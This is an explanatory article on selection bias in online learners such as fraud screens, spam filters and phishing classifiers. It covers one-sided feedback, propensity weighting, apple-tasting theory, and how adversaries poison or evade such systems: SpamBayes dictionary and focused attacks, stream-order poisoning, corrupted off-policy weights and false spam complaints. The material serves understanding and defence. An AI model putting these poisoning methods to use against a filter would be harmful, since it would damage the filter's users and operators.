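# Selection bias in online learning systems that face adversaries

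## How a deployed model comes to choose its own training data

An online learner is a machine-learning model that its operator keeps updating after release, on data that arrive as people use it. Spam filters work this way, and so do many systems that screen payments, score loan applicants, flag malicious software, rank videos or answer questions in a chat. Operators keep retraining these models because fraudsters change their methods and people's tastes shift, so a model trained only once becomes less accurate.

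When a case arrives, such as an email, a payment or a loan application, the model scores it and a rule turns the score into a decision. If the operator later learns how the case turned out, the case joins the training set for the next version. In many systems, though, the operator learns the outcome only if the decision was favourable. If a bank lets a payment through, it learns within weeks or months whether the cardholder disputes it, but if the bank rejects it, the bank usually never finds out whether the payment was fraudulent. Statisticians and economists call this one-sided feedback the problem of selective labels, while learning theorists call it apple tasting, because tasting an apple is the only way to learn whether it is rotten.

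Accepted cases are not a random sample of all cases, so a training set made of them has selection bias, meaning it differs systematically from the cases the model has to handle. The model's own decisions select these cases, creating a feedback loop in which each version shapes the training data for the next. This happens even without adversaries, but it gets worse when some people want the model to be wrong, because they can manipulate which cases are selected as well as the model itself.

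### What retraining minimises

Write x for the recorded features of a case and y for its true outcome. Let S = 1 if the operator observes the outcome and S = 0 if not. A loss function measures how far a prediction falls from the outcome. The operator wants a model with a small average loss over everything that arrives, which is the average under the distribution P(x, y). Retraining can only average over cases with S = 1, and as records pile up that average settles on

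E[loss | S = 1], the average under P(x, y | S = 1).

Bayes' rule gives the relation between the two distributions:

P(x, y | S = 1) = P(x, y) · P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1).

Each kind of case therefore appears in the training data in proportion to how often it arrives, multiplied by the chance that anyone sees its outcome. A kind that the model always rejects never appears. Collecting more data in the same way does not correct this bias, because even ten million accepted payments only give a more precise estimate of the average for accepted payments, rather than for all payments.

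*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) derives the same relation for AI systems in which a fast predictor screens candidates before a slower component executes them. In the worst case, a candidate with an undeserved low score never runs, so it never produces the outcome that would have corrected the score. Wrongful rejections are therefore harder to detect than wrongful approvals. In payment screening, a fraud that the model approves tends to produce a complaint, but an honest payment that it blocks leaves no record that the payment was honest.

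### Weighting the cases that got through

The standard correction comes from survey statistics, where Horvitz and Thompson published it in 1952. If the operator sees the outcome of only one in twenty cases of some kind, each observed case of that kind should count twenty times. The propensity π(x) is the probability that a case with recorded features x has its outcome observed, and inverse-propensity weighting gives each observed case the weight 1/π(x). One line shows why this works:

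E[S · loss / π(x)] = E[P(S = 1 | x, y) · loss / π(x)] = E[π(x) · loss / π(x)] = E[loss].

The line depends on two conditions. Replacing P(S = 1 | x, y) with π(x) is valid only if selection depends on the recorded features and on nothing else related to the outcome; statisticians then call the labels "missing at random". Dividing by π(x) requires the propensity to be above zero for every x that can arrive, which is called positivity or overlap. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) uses both conditions to recover the best attainable trade-offs between accuracy and fairness from partly observed outcomes. When the paper places no restriction on how selection works, the data give only a range of answers.

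A hard threshold violates positivity. If the rule blocks every payment with a score above 0.8, π(x) is zero in that region, and weighting cannot replace the missing observations. *A framework for causal inference* (2020) distinguishes random violations of positivity, which an overfitted propensity model can produce, from structural ones, where the features fully determine the decision. A blocking threshold causes a structural violation, so a larger sample does not fix it. The 2026 paper on screened candidates points out that randomizing only among cases that meet the bar for acceptance does not help either, because all other cases keep a probability of zero.

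*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls positivity "rarely reasonable" for selective labels, since the cases that people find easiest to reject never enter the labelled data. A model trained on the rest can score those cases only by extrapolating. A follow-up paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), adds that such extrapolation needs strong assumptions about functional form, for example that risk keeps rising along the same curve beyond the last observed case. Nobody can check that assumption without labels for the rejected cases.

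Propensities that are small but not zero also cause trouble. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026) applied the weights where one group of items had a 90% chance of selection and another had 1%. Weight ratios reached 681,289 to 1, and after weighting the groups still differed by 22 times the tolerated amount. The true probabilities would give a ratio of only 90 to 1, so the model that estimated them presumably made the problem much worse. For such cases the paper recommends stratification, which means making a separate estimate for each group, so that a group with few selected items makes only its own estimate unreliable. This is sensible advice, but stratification cannot produce an estimate for a group with no selected items.

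A human reviewer can break the other condition. Suppose an analyst phones a customer, hears something odd and blocks the payment, and nobody records the call. Among payments with identical recorded features, the released ones are now safer than the blocked ones, so giving them more weight makes the whole group look safer than it is. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge who knows more about a defendant than the file contains. This problem doesn't arise if the model alone decides, from features that the operator stores, because the score is a function of x and the weights can account for it. The operator must still log the propensity with each decision, because every new version of the model changes it. As a rule of thumb, fully automated systems have trouble with positivity rather than with unrecorded knowledge, which is mainly a problem for systems with human reviewers.

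Researchers have tried several ways to correct for the reviewer's influence on which outcomes are observed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats differences between decision-makers as an instrumental variable, meaning one that affects selection but has no direct effect on the outcome. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) fits a model to the observed outcomes and uses its predictions for everyone, but under an assumption that rules out unrecorded knowledge.

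Liu and colleagues take a more cautious approach and fill in the missing outcomes in the way that makes the current rule hardest to beat. When accuracy means the share of correct classifications, they do this by assuming that the current rule was right about every case nobody checked. If a rival rule is still more accurate under that assumption, and no less fair, it beats the current rule whatever the missing outcomes were. An operator who retrains on pseudo-labels (the model's own predictions treated as true outcomes) also assumes that the current rule was right about those cases, usually without meaning to. Even Liu and colleagues' comparison requires some observed cases of both outcomes at practically every feature value, which a hard threshold rules out.

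### Ten thousand payments

In an invented example, a bank receives 10,000 payments in each round. Of these, 9,000 are ordinary payments, 1% of which are fraudulent. The other 1,000 are of a kind that the model flags and the bank always blocks, and 30% of them are fraudulent. Then the fraudsters behind the 300 flagged frauds disguise their payments as ordinary ones.

| | Payments | Frauds | Fraud rate | Outcomes the bank observes |
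|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: ordinary | 9,000 | 90 | 1% | all |
| Before: flagged | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | none |
| After: ordinary in appearance | 9,300 | 390 | 4.2% | all |
| After: flagged | 700 | 0 | 0% | none |

Before the disguise, the bank's new data show a fraud rate of 1%, but the true rate across all payments is 3.9%. Without assumptions about the blocked payments, the bank can conclude only that the overall rate is between 0.9% (if none of the blocked payments are fraud) and 10.9% (if all of them are).

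The bank can close this gap with an audit sample, releasing a random 5% of flagged payments whatever their score. About 15 of the 50 released payments turn out to be fraud. Counting each one twenty times gives an estimate of about 300 frauds among the flagged payments. Adding the 90 frauds the bank already observes gives about 390, the correct total.

After the disguise, recorded fraud quadruples to 4.2%, although the total number of frauds is still 390. The bank could easily conclude that fraud is rising and lower the threshold. The 700 payments it still blocks in every round are all harmless, but it cannot discover this from the data on accepted payments.

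The audit helps again by releasing 5% of the 700 flagged payments, or 35, none of which is fraud. If the true fraud rate were p, the chance of 35 clean payments would be (1 − p)³⁵, which drops to 5% when p is about 8%. The bank can therefore put the rate below about 8% with 95% confidence, which rules out the old figure of 30%. To show that flagged payments are safer than ordinary ones, which have a fraud rate of 4.2%, the bank needs about 70 clean releases, or two rounds of auditing. Before the disguise, the audit let about 15 frauds through per round, and payment firms have to weigh such losses against what the audit tells them.

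### When evasion turns into poisoning

Security researchers distinguish two broad ways of misleading a model. Evasion changes an input so that the current model misjudges it. Poisoning supplies examples, labels or ratings meant to worsen or steer the next version. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates the two by timing, placing poisoning in the training stage and evasion after deployment. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) made a similar distinction between "causative" attacks, which influence the training data, and "exploratory" attacks, which don't affect training.

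Evasion and poisoning are harder to separate for an online learner, because its training data come from deployment. The 300 disguised payments start as evasion. Once accepted, they join the training set with whatever outcome the bank records. If the cardholders dispute them, they are correctly labeled as fraud, but the next version becomes more likely to flag ordinary payments by honest customers. If nobody complains in time, they are labeled as honest payments and poison the training data, whether or not the fraudsters intended it.

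Patient attackers can exploit the retraining schedule. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on a detector that learns the normal pattern of network traffic and retrains every week. The attacker sends meaningless extra traffic along the route of a planned attack and increases it by a fixed factor each week. When the extra traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, within a few weeks the detector was missing a significantly larger share of later attacks. Slower growth took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice.

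### How an adversary defeats the correction

An operator can satisfy both conditions for weighting and still end up with a wrong model, for example if the adversary moves cases between regions after the operator has estimated the weights. Weighted records describe the population they came from. Suppose the bank audits in March and the fraudsters switch to ordinary-looking payments on the first of April. The March audit, though correctly weighted for March, still contributes 15 frauds at a weight of 20, and a model trained on it still estimates a 30% fraud rate among flagged payments. Propensities that the bank inferred from old logs, rather than set itself, go out of date in the same way. The 2026 paper on screened candidates explicitly leaves open how large the smallest propensity must be to keep up with such drift.

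False features cause a different problem. If a fraudster enters a false address, both the weight and the eventual outcome are attached to that false value. The weighted average is still correct for the records as entered, but it measures fraud among payments that look ordinary, and fraudsters can strongly influence that rate. An audit reveals the outcome of such a payment but does not detect the false address. If a reviewer notices the false address and blocks the payment without recording why, the labels are also no longer missing at random.

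The adversary can also inject records or labels, and the weights magnify the effect. In the audit of 50 flagged payments, each record has a weight of 20, so one false label moves the estimated fraud rate for the flagged kind by two percentage points. One false label among 9,000 ordinary payments moves their estimated rate by about a hundredth of a point. Correctly labelled records can work just as well. A fraudster who sends 1,000 harmless payments of the flagged kind cuts that kind's fraud rate from 30% to 15%, and the weighted estimate will accurately reflect the drop because the payments really did arrive.

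In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested how far an attacker can distort estimated weights. Off-policy evaluation uses records collected under an old decision rule to judge a new one, weighting each record by how much more likely the new rule was to produce it than the old one. The attacker slightly altered the recorded states, which corrupted the estimate of the old rule and therefore the weights. On a grid-navigation task, errors were about 97% to 98% with plain weights and practically zero with normalised weights, which are divided by their sum so that no single record can dominate.

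Normalised methods were usually more robust, though one was off by 100% on a task of driving a car up a hill. The paper is unclear about how many records the attacker altered in these comparisons (its summary table implies all of them, but its introduction gives 3% to 5%), so the overall pattern is more reliable than the sizes of the errors. Lobo and colleagues had also set a floor of 1% under the estimated probabilities, a common safeguard, but this was not enough because the weights multiply over a sequence of decisions. In a one-step choice to accept or reject, the same floor would cap a weight at 100. An operator who draws the audit sample at random and logs the probability is safer still, since there is no estimated propensity to corrupt, though an attacker can still target the labels and the stream of cases.

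### Where the attacks sit among feedback loops

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) sorts feedback loops by the part of the system that a decision changes. The examples below are from the paper.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up next time | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
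| Individual | A person's actual characteristics | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The recorded features only | Repaying a loan raises the credit score |
| Outcome | The result itself | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |
| ML model | The training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan |

In one-sided feedback, or the ML model loop, the pair (x, y) enters the data set only when the decision is positive. Feedback loops are not always harmful. In one simulation of a recommender, a feature loop removed an initial error in the measurement of one group's interests. But in another, a sampling loop shrank one of two equally large groups of users to 89 out of 1,000.

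Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people react strategically to earlier decisions in order to get better ones. Fraudsters who change their behavior, for instance by making smaller purchases, create an adversarial individual loop, while those who only falsify what the bank records create an adversarial feature loop. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart, and in the payments example both produce the same 4.2%. The distinction matters for the remedy, because checking an address helps against a false one but not against a real change in behavior.

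Injected records and labels fit the scheme less well. They act on the training data, which the ML model loop covers, but a saboteur who only wants the filter to fail is not seeking a better decision for himself. In the 24 papers that Pagan and colleagues reviewed, the adversarial examples all concern individual or feature loops, which leaves the adversarial cell for the ML model loop empty. That probably reflects the fairness literature they searched, since NIST dates the first poisoning attacks in cybersecurity to 2006. The scheme therefore also has no separate entry for the combination in the payments example, where a disguise changes the features and a threshold then determines which disguised cases the model learns from.

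### Why the order of examples matters

A model trained once on a fixed data set can treat its examples as a heap. An online learner processes them in sequence, and Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, gave an early statement of what follows for an attacker: "data order now matters". Their learner is a linear classifier that takes a small step after each example,

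new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the regularised loss on that example,

so one altered example affects every later version. The attacker may change at most K examples in the stream and wants to maximise errors, either in the final version alone or summed over all versions along the way.

The best points in the stream to attack depended on the attacker's goal and the learning rate. With a constant or slowly falling rate, attacks on the final version were concentrated at the end of the stream, while attacks on all versions were mostly at the beginning. With a rapidly falling rate, the beginning was the best target for both goals, and the learner was easier to damage. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that such a learner relies too heavily on a few early examples. They suggest averaging over many recent versions as a defence, but did not test it.

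These experiments were small, with streams of 400 examples, and the attacker knew the entire stream in advance. Real fraudsters don't know what payments will arrive next week, so the results are best read as a worst case. In one respect, however, the set-up is easier for the learner than real life, because every example arrives with its label, whatever the model predicted. Under one-sided feedback, the current version of the model has to accept an example before it can influence the next version, and poisoned examples that arrive early also affect which later examples are accepted.

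## Spam filters that learn only from the mail people see

A spam filter sorts incoming mail into an inbox and a spam folder. Users who never open the spam folder can report a scam in the inbox, but not a job offer that the filter wrongly blocked, so the operator gets corrections from them only for delivered mail.

### A learner that can only lower its scores

The Perceptron, a simple classifier from the late 1950s, keeps a weight for each feature of a message, such as each word. It adds up the weights of the words that occur, delivers the message if the total is zero or more, and otherwise blocks it. Write x for the features (1 if a word occurs, 0 if not), w for the weights and y for the truth, with +1 for good mail and −1 for spam. After a correct decision nothing changes. After a mistake the update is

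new w = old w + η · y · x,

where η is a fixed step size. A good message in the spam folder raises the weights of its words, and spam in the inbox lowers them. Sculley (2007), in *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering*, quotes the classical guarantee: if some set of weights separates good mail from spam with a gap of γ (after scaling all messages to the same length), the Perceptron makes at most 1/γ² mistakes, however long the stream.

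A user who never opens the spam folder never supplies a correction with y = +1, so no weight can rise. The table shows a hypothetical mailbox in which two kinds of message alternate. All weights start at zero, and the step size is 1.

| Message | Truth | All corrections arrive | Corrections for delivered mail only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "invoice", "meeting" | good | score 0, delivered | score 0, delivered |
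| 2. "invoice", "free" | spam | 0, delivered | 0, delivered |
| 3. "invoice", "meeting" | good | −1, blocked | −1, blocked |
| 4. "invoice", "free" | spam | −1, blocked | −2, blocked |
| 5. "invoice", "meeting" | good | 1, delivered | −1, blocked |
| 6. "invoice", "free" | spam | −1, blocked | −2, blocked |

Both filters block the third message because "invoice" just appeared in spam. If the user rescues it, "invoice" goes back to 0, "meeting" rises to 1, and the filter makes no more mistakes. If nobody looks at the blocked message, "invoice" stays at −1 and the filter blocks every later message about an invoice.

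The collapse is faster with richer features. The filters in Sculley's paper recorded which strings of four characters occur in the first 3,000 characters of a message, including the headers. Almost any two emails share some of these strings, if only from the headers. A Perceptron that uses such features, starts with all weights at zero, and receives labels only for delivered mail would therefore block almost everything after a user reports the first spam.

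The 1/γ² guarantee still holds for corrections, so it limits how much spam gets delivered, but not how much good mail is lost. Spam complaints drop to nothing, and an operator who watches only complaints would conclude that the filter is excellent. Sculley's other 2007 paper, *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*, reports that this kind of feedback "can cripple" the Perceptron and other learners that update only on their mistakes.

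### The apple-tasting game

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long named this problem apple tasting and developed its first theory, published in full in 2000. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes the setup. In each of T rounds, an adversary picks a message and its true label, and shows the learner only the message. The learner accepts or rejects the message, and sees the label only if it accepts. Accepting a bad message and rejecting a good one both count as mistakes. Because the messages come from an adversary, any guarantee has to hold for every possible sequence of them, including one that a spammer composed. In the simplest version, called the realizable case, some rule in a known class labels every message correctly.

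Helmbold and his co-authors showed how to convert an ordinary learner, built for full feedback, into one that can learn when it sees labels only for the items it accepts. The converted learner accepts whenever the ordinary learner would, and otherwise accepts with a small probability p. If the label then shows that the ordinary learner was wrong, the ordinary learner gets the correction.

Suppose that with full feedback the ordinary learner wrongly accepts at most M₊ messages and wrongly rejects at most M₋. A short calculation gives the price of the conversion. The learner's own wrong acceptances all come to light, so they number at most M₊. The coin lets in at most pT bad messages on average. A wrong rejection comes to light with probability p each time, so the learner loses fewer than 1/p good messages, on average, before each correction, and it needs at most M₋ of those corrections. The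 expected total is at most

M₊ + pT + M₋/p,

which is smallest at p = √(M₋/T), where it equals M₊ + 2√(T·M₋).

If M₋ = 4, the best p over 10,000 messages is 2%, and the bound is M₊ + 400 mistakes. Over a million messages, the best p falls to 0.2% and the bound rises to M₊ + 4,000. The extra mistakes grow tenfold when the mail grows a hundredfold, so the error rate keeps falling. With full feedback, however, the bound would have been M₊ + 4 in both cases.

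An operator who doesn't know T in advance can lower the probability over time. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes a version from the original work that accepts against its own prediction with probability √((m+1)/t), where m is the number of mistakes so far and t is the number of apples tasted. The probability is 10% after three mistakes in 400 apples, and 1% after three in 40,000.

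T counts all the mail that arrives, so spammers can increase it by sending more. If they multiply total traffic by ten, the second term of the bound roughly triples, even though the number of good messages hasn't changed.

In general, even a cleverer learner can't avoid the square root, and a simplified version of an argument that Raman and colleagues use shows why. In this version, 100 unknown senders write 100 messages each, one sender after another, and at most one sender is honest. With full feedback, a learner could reject everything, correct itself after the honest sender's first message, and make only one mistake. Under one-sided feedback, it has to test senders by accepting their messages. If it has at least an even chance of testing each sender, it will accept about 50 bad messages or more when nobody is honest. If there is a sender it will probably never test, the adversary makes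 that sender the honest one, and the learner can expect to lose more than 50 good messages. Either way, the expected number of mistakes is at least about half the square root of 10,000, the total number of messages.

In the reverse case, where exactly one sender is a spammer, the learner can limit itself to one mistake by accepting all mail until the first spam and then blocking that sender. One-sided feedback leads to many mistakes when a few good cases are hidden among many bad ones, as is roughly true of a spam folder.

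### What later theory settled

Raman and colleagues proved that in the realizable version, the best achievable number of mistakes must either stay constant, grow like √T or grow like T, depending on the class of rules. It stays constant for any finite class, because the learner can accept a message whenever any remaining rule would accept it, and each bad message it lets in eliminates at least one rule. But the constant can be far larger than the number of messages anyone receives, as it is for a class with a rule for every combination of 300 words.

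They also worked out what happens when no rule is always right, a question that Helmbold and his co-authors had left open. Performance is then measured by regret, which is how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best fixed rule would have made. Worst-case regret lies between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT ln T), where L, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when it sees every label and some rule in the class is always right. The lower limit applies even to learners that see every label. With noisy labels, then, never seeing the mail sent to the spam folder worsens the worst-case rate by at most a logarithmic factor.

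The algorithm keeps a running weight for each candidate rule and accepts every message with at least a small probability. It divides each observed loss by the probability of accepting that message, which applies inverse-propensity weighting in an online learner. For 1,000 candidate rules and a million messages, the guarantee is at most about 7,900 more mistakes than the best rule makes, with a minimum acceptance probability of just under 0.2%.

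Almost all of these methods make random choices. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, showed that a learner can work without randomness, but its mistake bound grows by a factor of about √(log T). A spammer who could reproduce the state of such a filter could predict which doubtful message it will accept next, but the bound would still apply because it holds for every sequence of messages.

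Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose the order in which it judges the cases, like a company deciding which applicants to interview next. In the realizable version four growth rates then occur: constant, growing but at most logarithmically, about √n for n cases, and linear. Choosing the order makes some classes much easier, but it doesn't rescue the learner with one honest sender among many. By their theorem that class stays at about √n. A mail filter has little freedom to choose anyway, because people expect their mail to arrive promptly. (Applicants who change their own features in order to be accepted need a different model, which comes up under lending.)

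All these guarantees compare the learner with a fixed rule, which is their weak point for spam. If spammers change their methods every month, the best fixed rule for the whole year may be a bad filter, and a learner with low regret may be no better.

### Spending labels near the boundary

Random acceptance is wasteful because most of the extra messages it lets through are obvious spam. In a study of learning from one-sided feedback, Sculley found that the apple-tasting conversion may use more labels than it needs to perform well, and tested two alternatives.

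In label-efficient active learning, the learner requests labels mainly for messages it is unsure about. When feedback is one-sided, it must deliver a doubtful message to get its label. Sculley's companion paper on spam describes several rules for choosing which labels to request. One rule requests a label with probability b/(b + |p|), where p now denotes the message's score and |p| its distance from the boundary between good mail and spam. With b = 0.1, the probability is 100% for a message on the boundary, 50% at distance 0.1, and 10% at distance 0.9. It is never zero, so positivity holds.

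A cruder rule requests labels only for messages within a fixed distance of the boundary. Sculley points out that a filter that is confidently wrong from the start would then never request the labels that could correct it, and would be "never in doubt, but never correct". In practice the rule worked, because linear classifiers that learn in small steps tend to make low-confidence mistakes before high-confidence ones.

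The companion paper tested these rules on two public collections of 92,189 and 37,822 messages from the spam competitions at TREC, a conference series that evaluates text-retrieval systems. The rules did better than requesting labels at random and beat the label-requesting methods entered in the 2006 competition by at least an order of magnitude. Sculley and Wachman (2007), in *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, tried a variant of the fixed-distance rule in the 2007 competition. In the companion paper's tests, however, the filter could request a label for any message, blocked or not. The results therefore show how few labels a filter needs when a user labels every message it selects, which is easier than learning when nobody opens the spam folder.

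The other alternative in the one-sided study was to use an unmodified margin-based learner, which worked, "somewhat surprisingly" in the paper's words. Such learners also update after correct decisions that were close. The Perceptron with Margins, for example, updates whenever the label y times the score is at most some margin m, so a good message that barely reaches the inbox still raises the weights of its words.

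In the invented mailbox above, with a margin of 1, the first good message scores 0 and raises the weights of "invoice" and "meeting" to 1. The spam that follows lowers "invoice" back to 0, but "meeting" stays at 1, so the next good message is delivered. Two pieces of spam get through, and from the fifth message on the filter classifies everything correctly without anyone opening the spam folder. The ordinary Perceptron learned nothing from the first good message because it had classified it correctly.

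According to the one-sided study, both alternatives can be significantly more effective than the conversion, even when one class of messages is rare. But the margin learner has no guarantee. If the invented mailbox had started with the spam, "invoice" would have dropped to −1 at once, and the filter would have blocked the first good message despite the margin. An operator can reduce that risk by training the filter on some trusted mail before release. The method also needs confirmation that a delivered message was good. Few people report good mail, so in practice the filter has to treat unreported messages as good.

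Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile (2010), in *Learning noisy linear classifiers via adaptive and selective sampling*, built the extra acceptances into the threshold itself. Their filter fits its weights by regularised least squares, an ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights, and forwards a message if

score + ‖x‖ · √(K ln t / N) ≥ 0.

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the feature vector, t the number of messages so far, N the number of labels obtained and K a constant. The square root term lets through messages that the filter would otherwise narrowly reject. For K = 1 and feature vectors of length 1, it is about 0.13 after 1,000 messages and 400 labels, and about 0.02 after 100,000 messages and 20,000 labels. A filter with few labels delivers nearly every message, which protects it early on, when the Perceptron gets stuck.

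If the filter stops forwarding mail, N stays fixed while ln t keeps growing, so the allowance widens again and some blocked messages eventually get through. But the logarithm grows so slowly that, with no new labels, the filter would have to process a trillion messages to double the allowance it had after 1,000. Cavallanti and colleagues tested their methods mainly on 20,000 Reuters news stories and found that they compared favourably with earlier ones, including the apple-tasting conversion. News agencies do not disguise their stories to get past a filter, so the test gives little evidence of how well the rule works against spammers.

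### Poisoning SpamBayes

In the best-known attack on a learning spam filter, Nelson and co-authors poisoned SpamBayes in 2008. Huang and colleagues, including Nelson, later described the experiments again. SpamBayes estimates how likely a message containing each word is to be spam, uses a statistical test to combine these estimates, and labels the message good, spam or unsure.

In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages stuffed with ordinary words. When the filter trains on them as spam, every word in them gets a higher spam score, and legitimate mail that uses those words starts to look like spam. Suppose 5,000 of a filter's 10,000 training messages are good, and the attacker adds 100 messages that all contain a word previously found in 20 good messages and no spam. The word now occurs in 120 messages, of which 83% are spam. If it had occurred in 2,000 good messages instead, the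 spam share would still be below 5%. Rare words are thus easier to taint, but they seldom occur in future mail. Huang and colleagues describe the choice of words as a trade-off between how easily a word is tainted and how often it will appear.

The experiments used 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and let the attacker control up to 10% of the training set. The attacks used word lists from a spelling dictionary and from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, as well as a theoretically optimal list. They were highly effective even when the attacker controlled only a small percentage of the training set. The aim was to make the filter unusable, because a user who loses enough legitimate mail will probably switch it off and then see all the spam.

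A focused attack tries to make a spam filter block one expected message. For example, a dishonest firm might send a rival spam containing words likely to appear in a customer's order, so that the rival's filter blocks the order. Nelson and co-authors ran 200 such attacks on an inbox of 5,000 messages, with an attacker who guessed each word of the target message correctly half the time.

An operator can test each new training message by training the filter with and without it and comparing the two filters' results on trusted mail. A dictionary message should stand out because it damages the scores of so many words. A focused message is much harder to catch this way because it mainly harms a message that hasn't arrived yet and so isn't in the trusted set.

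### Attacks on a filter that hears only about delivered mail

In the SpamBayes experiments, the attack messages went straight into the training set as spam. If the filter learns only from delivered mail, a dictionary message has to reach the inbox before anyone can report it. The first one may succeed because it is full of ordinary words. But once a user reports it, the filter treats all those words as stronger signs of spam, and the next message with the same list will probably go to the spam folder, where the filter won't learn from it. The attacker can get around this by using different words each time. An operator who also trains on blocked mail, assuming all of it is spam, removes the obstacle for the attacker, since every blocked dictionary message then becomes another spam example.

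Users who check their spam folders rescue legitimate messages, and each rescue corrects what the filter learned about some of the tainted words. Without rescues, the damage lasts until the operator retrains the filter on other data. A focused attack benefits most from a lack of rescues, because its messages resemble legitimate mail and so reach the inbox easily, and because the victim doesn't know an order is missing.

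Evasion gets harder because users can report disguised spam that reaches the inbox, and the filter soon learns about any disguise that works on a large scale. Huang and colleagues note that real spammers mostly relied on such disguises, either garbling suspicious words or padding the message with harmless ones. When a user reports a padded message, the filter also counts it against the harmless words, so padding works as a slow dictionary attack, whether or not the spammer intends one.

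Attackers can also exploit filters that treat a message as legitimate when nobody reports it. They send harmless messages containing words they plan to use in later spam. Nobody complains, so the filter gives those words more weight as signs of legitimate mail. One-sided feedback slows this attack only because the messages must be delivered before the filter can learn from them.

Spammers can exploit the remedies for one-sided feedback. If a filter delivers a random 1% of the mail it would otherwise block, a spammer who sends a million such messages gets about 10,000 into inboxes. Sampling senders or whole campaigns instead of single messages, and limiting how many messages each sampled sender gets through, would reduce that number. Under the rule of Cavallanti and colleagues, a spammer can aim for the allowance just below the boundary, where delivery is certain. Each delivery adds a label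 and narrows the allowance, but the label is wrong if nobody reports the message as spam.

False reports can do more harm than any of these tricks. Sculley and Cormack found that mistaken or malicious user feedback could harm or even break the leading spam filters of the time, including recent winners at TREC. The modifications they tested worked when the wrong labels were spread at random, but real users' errors remained a difficult problem. Attackers also benefit when people don't check their spam folders. While a newsletter still reaches the inbox, readers who want it can outweigh a group of false complaints. Once the complaints push it over the spam threshold, those readers no longer see it and can't vouch for it.

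A spam complaint also has consequences outside the filter. According to *Ask a nerd*, a post by the newsletter service Buttondown, companies that send bulk mail for their customers immediately stop a sender from writing to anyone who has complained. If a sender's complaint rate passes a certain level, the company may warn, suspend or ban the sender. In extreme cases, internet providers may block a domain that many senders share, which also hurts innocent senders. A rival with enough mailboxes could therefore do real damage with false complaints even if the filter ignored them all. The filter also loses evidence with each complaint, because the mailbox's owner gets no more mail from that sender and so can't confirm or contradict the complaint.

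## A phishing classifier that models its attacker

Phishing emails imitate a bank, an employer or another trusted sender to get people to hand over passwords or money. A filter that learns from labelled mail reacts late, because nobody can label a new disguise until phishers have used it. L'Huillier, Weber and Figueroa (2009), in *Online phishing classification using adversarial data mining and signaling games*, tried to reduce this delay by treating phishing as a game and using the phishers' predicted behaviour in training. *Adversarial classification using signaling games with an application to phishing detection* (Figueroa, L'Huillier and Weber, 2017) gives a fuller account of the resulting classifier, called an Adversary-Aware Online Support Vector Machine.

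### The few examples that fix the boundary

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with as wide a gap as possible. Like the Perceptron, a linear SVM adds up the weights of a message's features, here with a constant b, to get the score w·x + b. Write y = +1 for phishing and −1 for legitimate mail, so that high scores are now bad. If y·(w·x + b) is at least 1 for every training message, the band around the boundary that contains no messages is 2/‖w‖ wide, so smaller weights mean a wider gap. Real mail rarely separates perfectly, and training therefore minimises

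½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

where C sets the penalty for messages inside the band or on the wrong side of it. A message well beyond the band on its correct side adds nothing to the sum, and deleting it leaves the boundary where it was. The boundary depends only on the other messages, called support vectors, which lie on the edge of the band, inside it or on the wrong side.

Solving this problem again after every email would be slow. Sculley and Wachman's relaxed online SVM for spam filtering solves it again only when a new message lands too close to the boundary or on the wrong side, and uses only a window of recent messages. Wang and Chaudhuri's learner needs less computation because it takes a single gradient step per message. For an SVM, that step shrinks all the weights slightly and, if the message violated the margin, adds a small multiple of y·x.

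### Sender against filter

In a signalling game, one player has private information and the other sees only what the first chooses to show. In the version by Figueroa and colleagues, chance first draws the sender's type, which combines an intention (regular or malicious) with a preferred kind of message, out of k kinds. A malicious sender may imitate another kind instead. The classifier sees the message but not the type, and decides whether the message is malicious.

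The classifier gains ε_M for recognising a malicious message and ε_R for recognising a regular one, and loses γ_M or γ_R for misjudging them. Let μ be the probability, given the message, that its sender is malicious; game theorists call this the classifier's belief. With these payoffs, blocking is at least as good as delivering if

μ·ε_M − (1 − μ)·γ_R ≥ (1 − μ)·ε_R − μ·γ_M,

which means that μ must be at least (ε_R + γ_R) / (ε_M + γ_M + ε_R + γ_R). If all four amounts are equal, the filter should block anything that is more likely than not to be phishing.

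An invented mailbox shows how the players' choices depend on each other. Of 1,000 messages, 880 are legitimate newsletters, 20 are genuine password notices and 100 are phishing. All the phishers would prefer to send a fake password notice. A phisher gains 1 if a message is delivered and loses 0.4 by disguising it as a newsletter. The filter can only tell notices from newsletters, and its four payoffs are equal.

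If the filter blocks every password notice, all the phishers switch to newsletters and it blocks only the 20 genuine notices. If it delivers every notice, the phishers return, and 100 of the 120 notices are phishing. The only stable outcome is a mixture in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. When the filter blocks 40% of notices, an open attempt is worth 0.6, the same as a disguised one, so phishers have no reason to prefer either. Blocking and delivering notices give the filter equal results when exactly half the notices are phishing, which requires 20 open attempts to match the 20 genuine notices.

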